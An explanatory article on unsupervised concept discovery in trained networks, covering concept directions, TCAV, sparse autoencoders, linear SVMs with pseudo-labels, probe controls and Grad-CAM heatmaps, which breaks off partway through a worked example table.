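# Unsupervised concept discovery with linear SVMs, Grad-CAM and spectral clustering

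## What it means to find a concept in a trained network

Concept discovery belongs to interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers look for patterns in a network's internal numbers that correspond to properties of its inputs, such as "striped" or "has a watermark". In unsupervised concept discovery, researchers don't specify the properties beforehand.

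Concept discovery can combine three standard tools. A linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two groups of points with a flat boundary, can supply a candidate pattern. Grad-CAM produces a heatmap showing which parts of an image contributed to a score. Spectral clustering groups items by similarity. Researchers developed the three tools separately, and a pipeline that joins them is a combination of published methods, not a single named method.

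### From an image to a point in feature space

A network that sorts pictures into a thousand classes might receive a photograph of a zebra as a 224-by-224 grid of pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the input is 150,528 numbers. The network passes these through a stack of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear rule, often replacing negative values with zero. The results are called activations. In a convolutional network, a common design for images, the activations roughly preserve the picture's spatial layout. A middle layer might hold a 14-by-14 grid with 512 numbers at each position, one for each of 512 channels. A channel is a single pattern detector that the network applies across the whole image. The last layer produces a score for each of the thousand classes, and the score for "zebra" should be the highest.

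The middle layer's activations form a list of 14 × 14 × 512 = 100,352 numbers, so the zebra photograph can be treated as a single point in a space of 100,352 dimensions. This is the layer's feature space. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) calls it activation space, and others call it latent space. Every picture has a point in this space, and training tends to put pictures with shared properties near each other. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of cats, whose points form a region because different cats score high on furriness, pointed ears and many other properties. A candidate concept is a direction, a region or a group of inputs in this space that some method has proposed but nobody has yet checked.

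### Concepts as directions

A direction in feature space is a list of weights, one per activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the products gives a single number that measures how far the input lies along that direction. The linear representation hypothesis holds that properties of the input correspond to such directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) popularized the idea in the following form. If property i has direction Wᵢ and is present with strength xᵢ, the activation vector is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … over all the properties present.

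The best-known evidence is older and comes from word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near "queen". Elhage and colleagues also give a general reason to expect directions. A neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum, so it can pick out a property stored along a direction in one step, while most other formats would take several layers.

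A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore store more properties than it has dimensions, provided few of them are present at once, although they interfere with each other somewhat. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition. It would explain why single neurons so often respond to unrelated things, and it means a researcher who inspects the channels one by one may miss most of what the layer holds.

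How far to trust the linear representation hypothesis depends on the version. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong form, in which all features are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. Researchers have found counterexamples to the strong form, such as the days of the week, which language models arrange in a circle. The weak form is hard to refute, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues propose making the claim about one model, one layer, one feature and one data set at a time. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise treats it as a family of hypotheses. Much current work assumes the hypothesis. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026), for instance, takes linearity as its premise and defines a concept as any interpretable high-level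 property, such as wearing a hat or being yellow.

One example in the survey shows that a probe's accuracy can depend heavily on the choice of feature. Researchers trained a network on records of the board game Othello, then tried to read the board from its activations with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on frozen features. The probe scored only 62–75% when predicting whether a square held a black or a white piece, but 99% when predicting whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The activations contained the information in both cases, but they encoded each piece relative to the player about to move rather than by color.

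*Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) points out that a probe may find a flat boundary between inputs with a property and inputs without it even when no single direction turns one kind into the other across all inputs.

### The supervised starting point

Most later work builds on a method that starts with a concept chosen by a person. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) used it in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* to measure, for example, how much "striped" matters to a network's zebra score. An analyst collects photographs of striped things and random photographs, runs both sets through the network, and records the activations at one layer. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The concept activation vector, v, is perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary in feature space and points toward the striped side.

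The next step brings in the network's output. Write f(x) for the activations of picture x and h for the rest of the network, which turns activations into the zebra score. The sensitivity of the score to the concept is

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

This value is the rate at which the zebra score rises or falls as the activations move a tiny distance in the striped direction. Kim and colleagues compute it for every zebra picture and call the fraction of pictures with a positive value the TCAV score (for "testing with concept activation vectors"). A TCAV score of 0.9 means that moving the activations slightly towards "striped" would raise the zebra score for nine in ten zebra pictures.

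Any two sets of pictures will yield a vector, even two random sets, so a vector alone does not show that the network has learned a concept. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random photographs, and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. They found that a standard image network was sensitive to stripes when classifying zebras and to red when classifying fire engines. Using only 30 pictures per concept, they also found that "arms" mattered more to the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried.

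The dumbbell result is a real discovery about the network, but somebody had to think of testing for arms. Earlier visualisations, which showed dumbbells with an arm attached, had already given the hint. Without a hint, the method offers no way to notice a missing concept. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) illustrates the problem with an artificial case. Suppose that a model's output depends on whether an odd or an even number of m independent yes-or-no properties hold, each as likely as not. Someone who knows all but one of the properties can predict the output no better than by tossing a coin. Real networks are rarely this sensitive to a single missing concept, but a list of concepts that all matter may still omit the one that matters most. Kim and colleagues left the automatic identification of concepts to future work.

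### Proposing, checking and naming

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two ways to study a network. A researcher can start with a concept and look for the part of the network that corresponds to it, as Kim and colleagues did, or start with the network, break it into parts and ask what each part does. Unsupervised discovery takes the second approach, which the paper divides into decomposing the network, describing the parts and validating the descriptions. For concepts, this means proposing a candidate, naming it and checking it.

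Proposing a concept, naming it and showing that it affects the network's output are separate tasks, but they are easy to confuse. A grid of nine similar pictures labelled "stripes" can seem to accomplish all three, even though the author may have misdescribed what the pictures share, or the name may fit a pattern that has no effect on the output.

Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, examines the naming step as a philosopher. He discusses a network trained to classify scenes such as airfields and hangars, in which other researchers found a unit that was most active on the parts of pictures showing aeroplanes. They concluded that the network had learned the concept "aeroplane". Räz argues that the same part of a picture fits many descriptions. Where people see an aeroplane, the network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Philosophers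 distinguish a concept's meaning from its extension, the set of things that fall under it. A limited set of pictures shows only part of an extension, and many meanings could share that part. The researchers had also matched the unit against a fixed list of concepts, so if the right concept was missing, they would have picked the wrong one that fit best. The activations alone therefore do not establish that the unit represents "aeroplane", and giving it that name requires human interpretation.

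This seems right, though it is less damaging than it sounds. If the network could be detecting either "aeroplane" or "shiny tube with bars", an experimenter can show it shiny tubes that are not aeroplanes. Räz thinks that combining methods and using synthetic images would partly overcome the problem.

### Meaningful and faithful

Two separate tests apply to a candidate concept. It is *meaningful* if a task shows that people recognise it as one thing; the researcher's impression is not enough. It is *faithful* if it corresponds to something the model uses to produce its output.

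An experiment by Kim and colleagues shows that a concept can be meaningful to people without being what mainly drives a network's output. They took pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, wrote captions such as "cab" on them, and trained four networks on versions of the data with different shares of wrong captions. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to see what each relied on. For cabs, every network relied more on the picture than on the caption. The researchers also showed 50 people heatmaps from two of the networks, made with two methods other than Grad-CAM, and asked how important the picture and the caption had each been. Across all the classes, people correctly identified the more important one 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For the cab class in the network trained on correct captions, they judged the caption more important, although the network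 had relied more on the picture.

The opposite failure, in which a network relies on a pattern that nobody understands, is harder to illustrate. Elhage and colleagues suggest that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might rely on some chemical structure that chemists do not yet recognise. Sharkey and colleagues cite an actual case, a small network that learned to add numbers in clock arithmetic using a Fourier transform, a decomposition into waves. Researchers understood the network's use of these waves only in retrospect.

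A linear probe cannot establish faithfulness by itself. Lee and colleagues consider a representation *formed* when a linear function can read the feature from the activations, and *used* when later computation depends on it. A probe with 99% accuracy is evidence that the representation has formed, but evidence that the network uses it comes from changing the activations and observing the output.

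### What "without human labels" leaves in

In unsupervised concept discovery, nobody has labelled the concepts, for example by marking which pictures are striped. The process usually still relies on a lot of human judgement. The network under study has often learned from class labels, so a method that finds stripes in a zebra classifier depends partly on people having labelled the zebras. An analyst who searches one class at a time uses the class labels again. Somebody also chose the images, and the method is unlikely to find a concept that never occurs in them. Some methods also train a classifier on pseudo-labels, which are training targets that an algorithm or the model itself produces. This training is supervised in form, although no person has named a concept.

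It is harder to say whether learning from captions counts as supervised. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) lists four earlier projects that learned from images paired with text, whose researchers called their approaches unsupervised, self-supervised, weakly supervised and supervised respectively. The paper introduces CLIP, which is now a common source of feature spaces for concept discovery. CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, that place their inputs in a shared space. Radford and colleagues trained it on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. For each batch of N pairs, training raises the cosine similarity (how nearly two vectors point the same way) of the N true pairs and lowers it for the N² − N mismatched ones. To classify a picture, CLIP encodes the class names as text and picks the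 one closest to the picture. It matched the accuracy of a standard network on ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples on which that network had trained.

An image pattern can be compared directly with words in the shared space, which makes it easier to name. The shared space also weakens the claim to work without labels, because a caption such as "striped cat" is in effect a concept label that someone wrote for another purpose. Radford and colleagues also gathered their image-text pairs using a list of 500,000 search terms drawn largely from English Wikipedia.

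### Sparse autoencoders and where they stand

The best-known unsupervised method for finding concept directions is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that approximates an activation vector as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. An encoder computes z = ReLU(Ex + b), where x is the activation vector, E and b are learned, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. A decoder reconstructs the vector as x̂ = Dz, plus a constant. The standard version is trained to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where the first term penalises reconstruction error and the second pushes most entries of z to zero. Each column of D is a candidate concept direction. The dictionary often has 16 to 64 times as many entries as the activation vector has dimensions, so the method can in principle undo superposition.

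Enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders has cooled since 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful requests to a language model. Linear probes were nearly perfect, even on kinds of prompt absent from their training data. A single dictionary entry did much worse, and a combination of about twenty fell behind the probes on the unfamiliar prompts. The team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but kept them as a tool, because they had helped find spurious features in data sets, which predict a label without being part of what it means. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) obtained similar results with simpler methods when looking for spurious features.

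Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, froze parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. These partly frozen versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, so a high score does not show that training has found the model's own concepts. A learned dictionary can still be better than chance, however. In *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026), learned features clearly beat a random dictionary of the same size at matching biomedical terms, and the random dictionary did worse than the unprocessed activations.

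The comparison with linear probes is also somewhat uneven, because Smith and colleagues trained their probes on prompts labeled harmful or harmless, whereas the autoencoders learned their directions without labels.

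## Proposing a concept with a linear SVM

Kim and colleagues' concept activation vector comes from a linear classifier, commonly a linear SVM. Many flat boundaries can usually separate two groups of points, and an SVM selects the one that leaves the widest gap between the groups. A given set of points and targets therefore yields one direction in feature space.

### The objective

Let x₁, …, xₙ be activation vectors, each with a target yᵢ of +1 or −1. Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, use SVMs to study the mistakes of image classifiers and write the soft-margin objective as

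minimise over w and b:  ½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w · xᵢ + b))

The vector w and the number b define the decision value h(x) = w · x + b for any input x. The boundary is the set of points where h(x) = 0. The sign of h(x) gives the predicted group, and its absolute value is proportional to the distance from x to the boundary.

The sum on the right penalises errors. A point on the correct side with a decision value of magnitude at least 1 adds nothing. Any other point adds its shortfall, so a positive with a decision value of 0.4 adds 0.6 and a positive with −0.5 adds 1.5. The first term favours a short w. The gap between the surfaces h = 1 and h = −1, called the margin, has width 2/‖w‖, so shortening w widens the margin. C sets how heavily errors count relative to the margin's width. The margin is "soft" because points may lie inside it, or on the wrong side, if that lowers the total of the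 two terms.

Suppose a two-dimensional feature space has positives at (3, 3) and (4, 2) and negatives at (1, 1) and (0, 2). For any C of at least 0.25, the solution is w = (0.5, 0.5) and b = −2. Both positives have a decision value of 1, since 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 3 − 2 = 1 and 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 − 2 = 1. Both negatives have a decision value of −1, so no point adds a penalty. The length of w is √0.5, and the margin is 2/√0.5 ≈ 2.83. A new point at (2, 3) has a decision value of 0.5, so it falls on the positive side but inside the margin, closer to the boundary than any training point.

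The candidate concept is the direction w. In this example, w weights both features equally, so an input shows more of the "concept" as the sum of its two features rises. In a real feature space, w might have 768 entries that mean nothing to a reader, so an analyst would instead sort the images by decision value and look at those with the highest and lowest values. The direction that best separates two groups may still be the wrong one for editing activations.

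C affects the direction as well as the margin. With C = 0.05, the penalty for errors is so small that the solution becomes w = (0.3, 0.1), about 27 degrees from the first answer. This is the direction from the average of the negatives, (0.5, 1.5), to the average of the positives, (3.5, 2.5). When the two groups are the same size, a small enough C always reduces the SVM to subtracting one average from the other. Jain and colleagues choose C by cross-validation. They train on half of the images, test on the other half, swap the halves, and keep the value that predicts best.

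### Where the targets come from

An SVM needs a label for every training point, so unsupervised discovery with an SVM relies on pseudo-labels. The choice of pseudo-label largely determines what the SVM will find.

Clustering is the most direct source of targets for the SVM. The k-means algorithm, for example, places a chosen number of centres in feature space, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. An analyst can then give the members of one cluster the target +1 and all other points −1. This favours concepts that contribute most to distances in feature space. If a background colour shifts many activations and a watermark shifts only a few, the clusters may reflect the colour and miss the watermark, even if the network's output depends on the watermark.

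Jain and colleagues train one linear SVM per class to predict a classifier's mistakes. They run the trained classifier on held-out images and, within each class, label the images it classified correctly +1 and the rest −1. Suppose a network has learned the class "old" from faces that are mostly male. Its mistakes on that class will tend to be on women, so w will point from women towards men. This requires labels for age but not for gender. They train the SVMs on CLIP features rather than the network's own because a network that has memorised the few old women in its training set may place their features far from those of old women it wasn't trained on.

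Using mistakes restricts the search to properties that correlate with failure. If a network recognises every zebra by its stripes, it makes no mistakes that involve stripes, so the SVM is unlikely to find them. The SVM also finds only one direction per class, so when a class has several unrelated weaknesses, it captures at best the most prominent one. Within these limits, the method recovers biases that experimenters planted.

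Targets can also give way to a rule that the concept should obey. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a direction that separates true statements from false ones without telling the probe which were which. They turned each yes–no question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One of the two must be true. From each "Yes" activation they subtracted the average of all the "Yes" activations, and likewise for "No", to remove the effect of the answer word itself. They then trained a linear probe whose output p lies between 0 and 1, minimising for each pair

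[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from satisfying the first by outputting 0.5 for every input. Like a linear SVM, the probe has a flat decision boundary, and its predictions could serve as pseudo-labels for training an SVM.

Burns and colleagues tested the method on ten data sets and six language models, but left one model out of the average because its training had included most of the data sets. Across the other five, the method answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after calibration and 83.7% for a supervised probe. When they put wrongly answered questions in front of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy stayed above 82%. The rule doesn't determine which side of the boundary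 is "true", so they reported the better of the two accuracies, which let a small amount of label information into the evaluation.

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Hänni generalises the idea to writing down the relations that a concept satisfies, then searching a model for features that satisfy them. In a model of a physical system, energy might appear as a quantity that stays constant as the system evolves but varies between random starting states. He also points out that this fails when other concepts satisfy the same relations. For example, the axioms for rational preferences hold for someone who ranks gambles by expected money, but also for someone who ranks them by the expected value of anything else.

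*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that the rule in Burns and colleagues' method has this weakness in an extreme form. Let h be any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether the question mentions an animal, coded as 1 or 0. For a probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h, the first term of the loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. One of the two probabilities is always 0, so the second term is 0 as well. Every property of the questions therefore attains the lowest possible loss, so the loss doesn't favor truth over any other property. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe will learn a given property.

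Farquhar and colleagues then tested what such probes learn. They took prompts that asked whether a film review was positive and added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each at random. K-means then separated the prompts by the added word, as did many of the probes trained with the consistency rule, and accuracy on the reviews' sentiment dropped to chance. When the prompts instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, the methods predicted that opinion. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the problem as one of salience, because subtracting the averages removes the most salient difference within a pair, the answer word, but the next most salient difference need not be knowledge. In practice, a consistency rule therefore seems to pick out prominent features much as clustering does, with the paired inputs largely determining which features are prominent.

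### Clustering differences between activations

An SVM trained on one positive and one negative example has an exact solution, in which w points from the negative to the positive. The difference between any two activation vectors therefore gives a linear classifier. In *The Deleuzian Representation Hypothesis*, Cornet, Besançon and Le Borgne (2025) collect many such differences and look for the ones that recur, without using any targets. The title refers to the philosopher Gilles Deleuze, who in 1968 described concepts in terms of repeated differences rather than shared essences.

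Given N inputs, they draw N random pairs, using each input once on each side of the subtraction. They run k-means on the N difference vectors and take the cluster centres as candidate concept directions. The number of clusters is the only setting to choose.

The justification comes from discriminant analysis, an older method for separating two classes. If the classes have means μ_A and μ_B and covariance matrices Σ_A and Σ_B, which describe how the points spread around each mean, the best separating direction is

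c ∝ (Σ_A + Σ_B)⁻¹(μ_A − μ_B)

When both classes spread equally in every direction, the matrices drop out and c is the difference between the means. Cornet and colleagues treat each of the two sampled inputs as the mean of an unknown class, so with equal spread the best direction is the difference between the inputs. Because real activations rarely spread so evenly, the researchers also derived a version that estimates the spread around each input. It did slightly worse on most of their tests, perhaps because covariances are hard to estimate in so many dimensions.

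Plain k-means also returned many near-duplicates. Along some difference vectors, nearly all inputs score close to zero and a few score very high, and these vectors dominate the distances. Cornet and colleagues therefore compute the skewness of all the inputs' scores along each difference vector, which is the average cubed deviation from the mean divided by the cube of the standard deviation. They reverse any vector with negative skewness, since only the axis matters, and then weight each vector by one over its skewness.

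To measure quality they used labelled attributes that the method had not seen. For each attribute, they fitted a one-variable logistic classifier to every candidate concept and kept the lowest loss. They describe the evaluation as covering five models, although the results list six: CLIP and DINOv2 for images, DeBERTa, BART and Pythia for text, and the Audio Spectrogram Transformer for sound. There were 874 attributes, including painters, parts of speech and kinds of sound. Most methods produced 6,144 candidates, eight per activation. The supervised baseline was linear discriminant analysis. Some of the losses were as follows (lower is better):

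| Model and attribute | Clustered differences | Best sparse autoencoder | Supervised baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, ImageNet classes | 0.0055 | 0.0096 | 0.0044 |
| CLIP, painter | 0.0119 | 0.0125 | 0.0084 |
| DINOv2, genre of painting | 0.1538 | 0.1429 | 0.1084 |
| DeBERTa, named entities | 0.0665 | 0.0775 | 0.0429 |
| BART, named entities | 0.2148 | 0.2719 | 0.6326 |
| Audio Spectrogram Transformer, sounds | 0.0164 | 0.0169 | 0.0164 |

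Clustered differences had the lowest loss of any unsupervised method on 13 of 20 tasks and an average rank of 1.65, compared with 2.65 for the best sparse autoencoder. The supervised baseline probably did poorly on BART because its assumptions failed there, so beating it on that task is not a strong result.

Both the differences and the skewness weights seem to matter. For painters in CLIP, the loss was 0.0133 when clustering the activations themselves, 0.0128 when clustering differences without the weights, and 0.0119 with the full method. For named entities in DeBERTa, the corresponding losses were 0.1184, 0.0841 and 0.0665. The weights also made the results more varied, raising one measure of the number of independent directions in CLIP from 18 to 124. Repeated runs mostly found similar concepts. For DINOv2 on ImageNet, their average best-match correlation was 0.79, compared with 0.60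 for the most consistent sparse autoencoder.

These results are good for such a simple method, but taking the best of 6,144 candidates for each attribute inflates the score of any large collection of directions. The comparison with sparse autoencoders of the same size is still fair. However, Cornet and colleagues did not include random directions, and Korznikov and colleagues' results with partly frozen autoencoders suggest that random baselines can be surprisingly strong. The measure also does not count concepts that nobody has labelled, which are the kind that unsupervised discovery is meant to find.

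Cornet and colleagues also steered models by adding a multiple α of a concept direction to the activations. They call this lossless because subtracting the same vector restores the original activations exactly, whereas steering through a sparse autoencoder adds reconstruction error. In BART, which normally reproduces its input, they changed the encoder's output along a direction that responded to country names. Subtracting it turned "Rio de Janeiro" into "February" and "country" into "city". Adding it inserted country names, most often the United States, into sentences unrelated to geography. In DeBERTa, a baseball direction changed "He scored 3 touchdowns in the first half" to "3 RBI in the first inning". In Gemma 3, directions for positive and negative sentiment, found in film reviews, changed the model's caption for Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*.

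The CLIP example starts with a Romantic painting of a ship. After removing the Romanticism direction and adding one for abstract art, the nearest paintings in the collection were abstract ships. This is weaker evidence than the BART examples because it only moves a point in feature space and looks up its new neighbours, while in BART the rest of the model had to process the altered activations. All of these examples were selected, so they show that steering can work but not how often.

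### Why a perfect fit proves little

Kim and colleagues warn that even two random sets of pictures yield a vector. This warning applies to every linear probe. Cover's 1965 theorem shows how easily a probe can separate such sets perfectly. The theorem concerns points in general position, meaning that no three lie on a line, no four lie in a plane, and so on up to the dimension of the space.

A straight line can split three such points on a sheet of paper in all eight possible ways, but it can split four points in at most 14 of the 16 possible ways. In the toy example above, the two missing labellings separate (3, 3) and (1, 1) from (4, 2) and (0, 2). No line can do this because the segment joining the first two points crosses the segment joining the other two at (2, 2).

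To count the splits in general, add one point at a time, as *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) does for boundaries that pass through the origin. Take any split of the existing points. If some boundary that produces it can pass exactly through the new point, a slight tilt puts the new point on either side, and one split becomes two. Otherwise the position of the new point is fixed and one split remains one. Requiring the boundary to pass through a given point uses up one dimension. Writing S(n, d) for the number of splits of n points in d dimensions, this gives

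S(n + 1, d) = S(n, d) + S(n, d − 1)

An SVM's boundary has an offset b, which acts like one extra dimension. With this offset, *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) gives an upper limit of 2[(n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose d)] on the number of ways the boundary can label n points in d dimensions. Points in general position reach this limit. When n is at most d + 1, the sum includes every nonzero binomial coefficient, so the limit is 2ⁿ, the number of all possible labellings.

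A common version of CLIP produces 768 features per image, so a linear boundary can perfectly separate any labelling of up to 769 images in general position. With 700 such images, an SVM with a high enough C can fit all 2⁷⁰⁰ labellings, including one made by tossing a coin for each image. The proportion of labellings that can be separated falls to half at 1,538 images, and *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) explains that the drop around that point becomes very sharp in high dimensions.

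General position is a strong assumption for real data, though. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) notes that it usually fails when data lie on low-dimensional structures, as researchers often assume images do. In the paper's extension of the theorem, the point at which half the labellings become inseparable depends on how many dimensions the data span. If the features of all the images lay in a 50-dimensional subspace, that point would come at about 100 images. The soft margin also makes coin-toss labels harder to fit, because separating them usually requires a narrow margin and hence a large w, which the objective penalises. Neither consideration makes a perfect score on 700 training images informative on its own.

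### Held-out accuracy and random labels

Testing the SVM on images it hasn't seen helps show whether it has found a real pattern. An SVM fitted to labels chosen by coin toss will be right about half the time on new images labeled the same way. Jain and colleagues also use held-out accuracy to measure how strong a pattern is, since a consistent kind of mistake should be easy to predict. They compute the SVM's accuracy separately on images the network classified correctly and incorrectly, then average the two. Otherwise, for a class that the network gets right 90% of the time, an SVM that always predicted "correct" would score 90%.

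Held-out accuracy can still mislead when the test data repeat something from the training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019) showed this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using probes that predict parts of speech from the activations of the language model ELMo. They built a control task by randomly assigning each word one of 45 tags and using that tag wherever the word appeared. If "dog" got tag 17 in the training sentences, it also had tag 17 in the test sentences. The tags contain no grammatical information, so a probe can predict them only by recognising individual words.

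A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags. A more flexible probe, with one hidden layer, scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's two scores its selectivity. The two probes were almost equally accurate on real parts of speech, but the linear probe's selectivity was 26.0 points and the other's was 4.5. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

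*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task gives a word such as "love" the same tag everywhere, although it can be a noun or a verb, so the best model for the control task is a pure memoriser. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probes read a randomly initialised model. The control score therefore depends on both the activations and the probe's capacity to memorise, so selectivity is harder to interpret than Hewitt and Liang intended.

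Researchers have adapted this basic idea to the different shortcuts a probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a probe could have scored well by using each state's position in the text, so one control shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 main probes still beat it. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports an unusually clean case, in which control probes on an odd-or-even task stayed within 0.2 percentage points of chance while the real ones were almost perfect. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) uses random directions as well as random labels, and scales each comparison by how much the control scores vary. For image concepts, a comparable control might give all the photographs from one source the same random label.

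### Predicting a cluster from the features that made it

Neither reply covers pseudo-labels that come from clustering the same features. If k-means divides the images into two clusters, each image belongs to the nearer centre, so the border between the clusters is the flat surface halfway between the two centres. A linear SVM can reproduce this border exactly. With enough images, it will also predict the cluster of a held-out image almost perfectly, because that image's cluster also depends on which side of the border it falls.

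This would happen even if the features formed a round cloud with no groups. K-means would split the cloud in half, and the SVM would recover that split. Accuracy on random labels would be about 50%, so selectivity would be close to 50 points, nearly twice the figure for Hewitt and Liang's linear probe. The candidate would score very well on both tests without corresponding to anything.

*The Signs Were Always There* (Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang, 2026) has a milder form of the problem. It groups the words in a language model's vocabulary by whether each activation is positive or negative. In one model the method found 682,323 candidate concepts, defined by a median of 137 activations each. The score for telling members from other words was 1.000, where 0.5 is chance, but this score measures agreement of signs, which is also how the method chose the members. Nalagatla and colleagues do require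 each cluster to be tighter than a random set of words of the same size. This rules out arbitrary sets, but a cluster could still be an arbitrary part of a continuous distribution. A more informative test applied features found on isolated words to the same concepts in running text, where the scores were between 0.82 and 0.96.

Targets from outside the feature space avoid the circularity. Whether a network misclassified an image doesn't depend on the CLIP features that Jain and colleagues use to predict it, so high held-out accuracy is evidence of a pattern in those features. Someone using clusters could form them in one network's feature space and train the SVM in another's. A good score would then mean that both networks' features support the same grouping. They could also repeat the whole procedure, including the clustering, after shuffling each feature separately across the images. Shuffling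 keeps each feature's range of values but destroys the relations between features, so if the SVM does just as well on the shuffled data, its accuracy on the original data is not evidence for a concept.

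## Locating and grouping the evidence with Grad-CAM and spectral clustering

Even an SVM that predicts well on held-out images reduces each image to a single decision value. A high value might come from a watermark in one photograph and a wooden fence in another. Grad-CAM can show which parts of each image contribute to the value, and spectral clustering can then group the images by their heatmaps.

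### From class activation maps to Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM generalises an older method, class activation mapping (CAM), which works only for networks with a particular kind of ending. In such a network, the last convolutional layer produces channels A¹, A², and so on, each a grid with Z positions. The network averages each channel over its grid and takes a weighted sum of the averages as the score for a class:

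S = Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aᵏᵢⱼ

The two sums can be swapped, so S also equals the sum of (1/Z) Σₖ wₖ Aᵏᵢⱼ over all positions (i, j). Each term is one position's share of the score, and the heatmap is the grid of these shares.

Many networks have further layers between the last channels and the score, so they have no single weight wₖ for each channel. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, put an average gradient in its place. For a score y, the weight of channel k and the resulting heatmap are

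αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ  and  M = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ)

The gradient ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ is how fast the score rises as channel k becomes more active at position (i, j). Averaging the gradients over all positions gives one weight per channel. Using these weights treats the later layers as linear, so the map is only approximate when they are not.

The ReLU removes positions with negative totals, which often belong to other classes. Selvaraju and colleagues tested its effect by drawing a box around the largest bright region of each map and comparing it with the true location of the object. Without the ReLU, the error rate rose from 59.7% to 75.0%. The maps located objects best at the last convolutional layer and got steadily worse at earlier ones. Even at the last convolutional layer, the map is coarse, only 14 by 14 in the networks tested, and it can miss thin objects such as bicycles.

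A heatmap can highlight the object without showing what the network used. To test for this, Selvaraju and colleagues covered one patch at a time in each of 2,510 images and recorded how much the class score changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the heatmap was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, which is weak but higher than the 0.208 for CAM and the 0.168 for guided backpropagation, a method that traces gradients back to individual pixels and discards the negative ones along the way.

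### A heatmap for the SVM's score

The score y doesn't have to belong to a class. Any quantity that depends smoothly on the activations will do, including an SVM's decision value. Suppose an analyst averages each channel over its positions and trains a linear SVM on the averages. The decision value is then

h = Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aᵏᵢⱼ + b

Apart from the offset b, this is the CAM formula. The gradient of h with respect to Aᵏᵢⱼ is wₖ/Z at every position, so the average is also wₖ/Z, and the heatmap is ReLU((1/Z) Σₖ wₖ Aᵏ). It shows where the features with positive SVM weights outweigh those with negative ones. Selvaraju and colleagues give the weight as wₖ in their main text and derive the factor 1/Z in an appendix, where they note that rescaling the map for display removes it. Keeping the factor is useful here because the map's values before the ReLU then sum to h − b.

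In an example with two channels on a 2-by-2 grid, Z = 4, the SVM weights are 2 and −1, and the offset is −0.5. The Grad-CAM weights are 0.5 and −0.25.

| Position | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Weighted sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 0 | 2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
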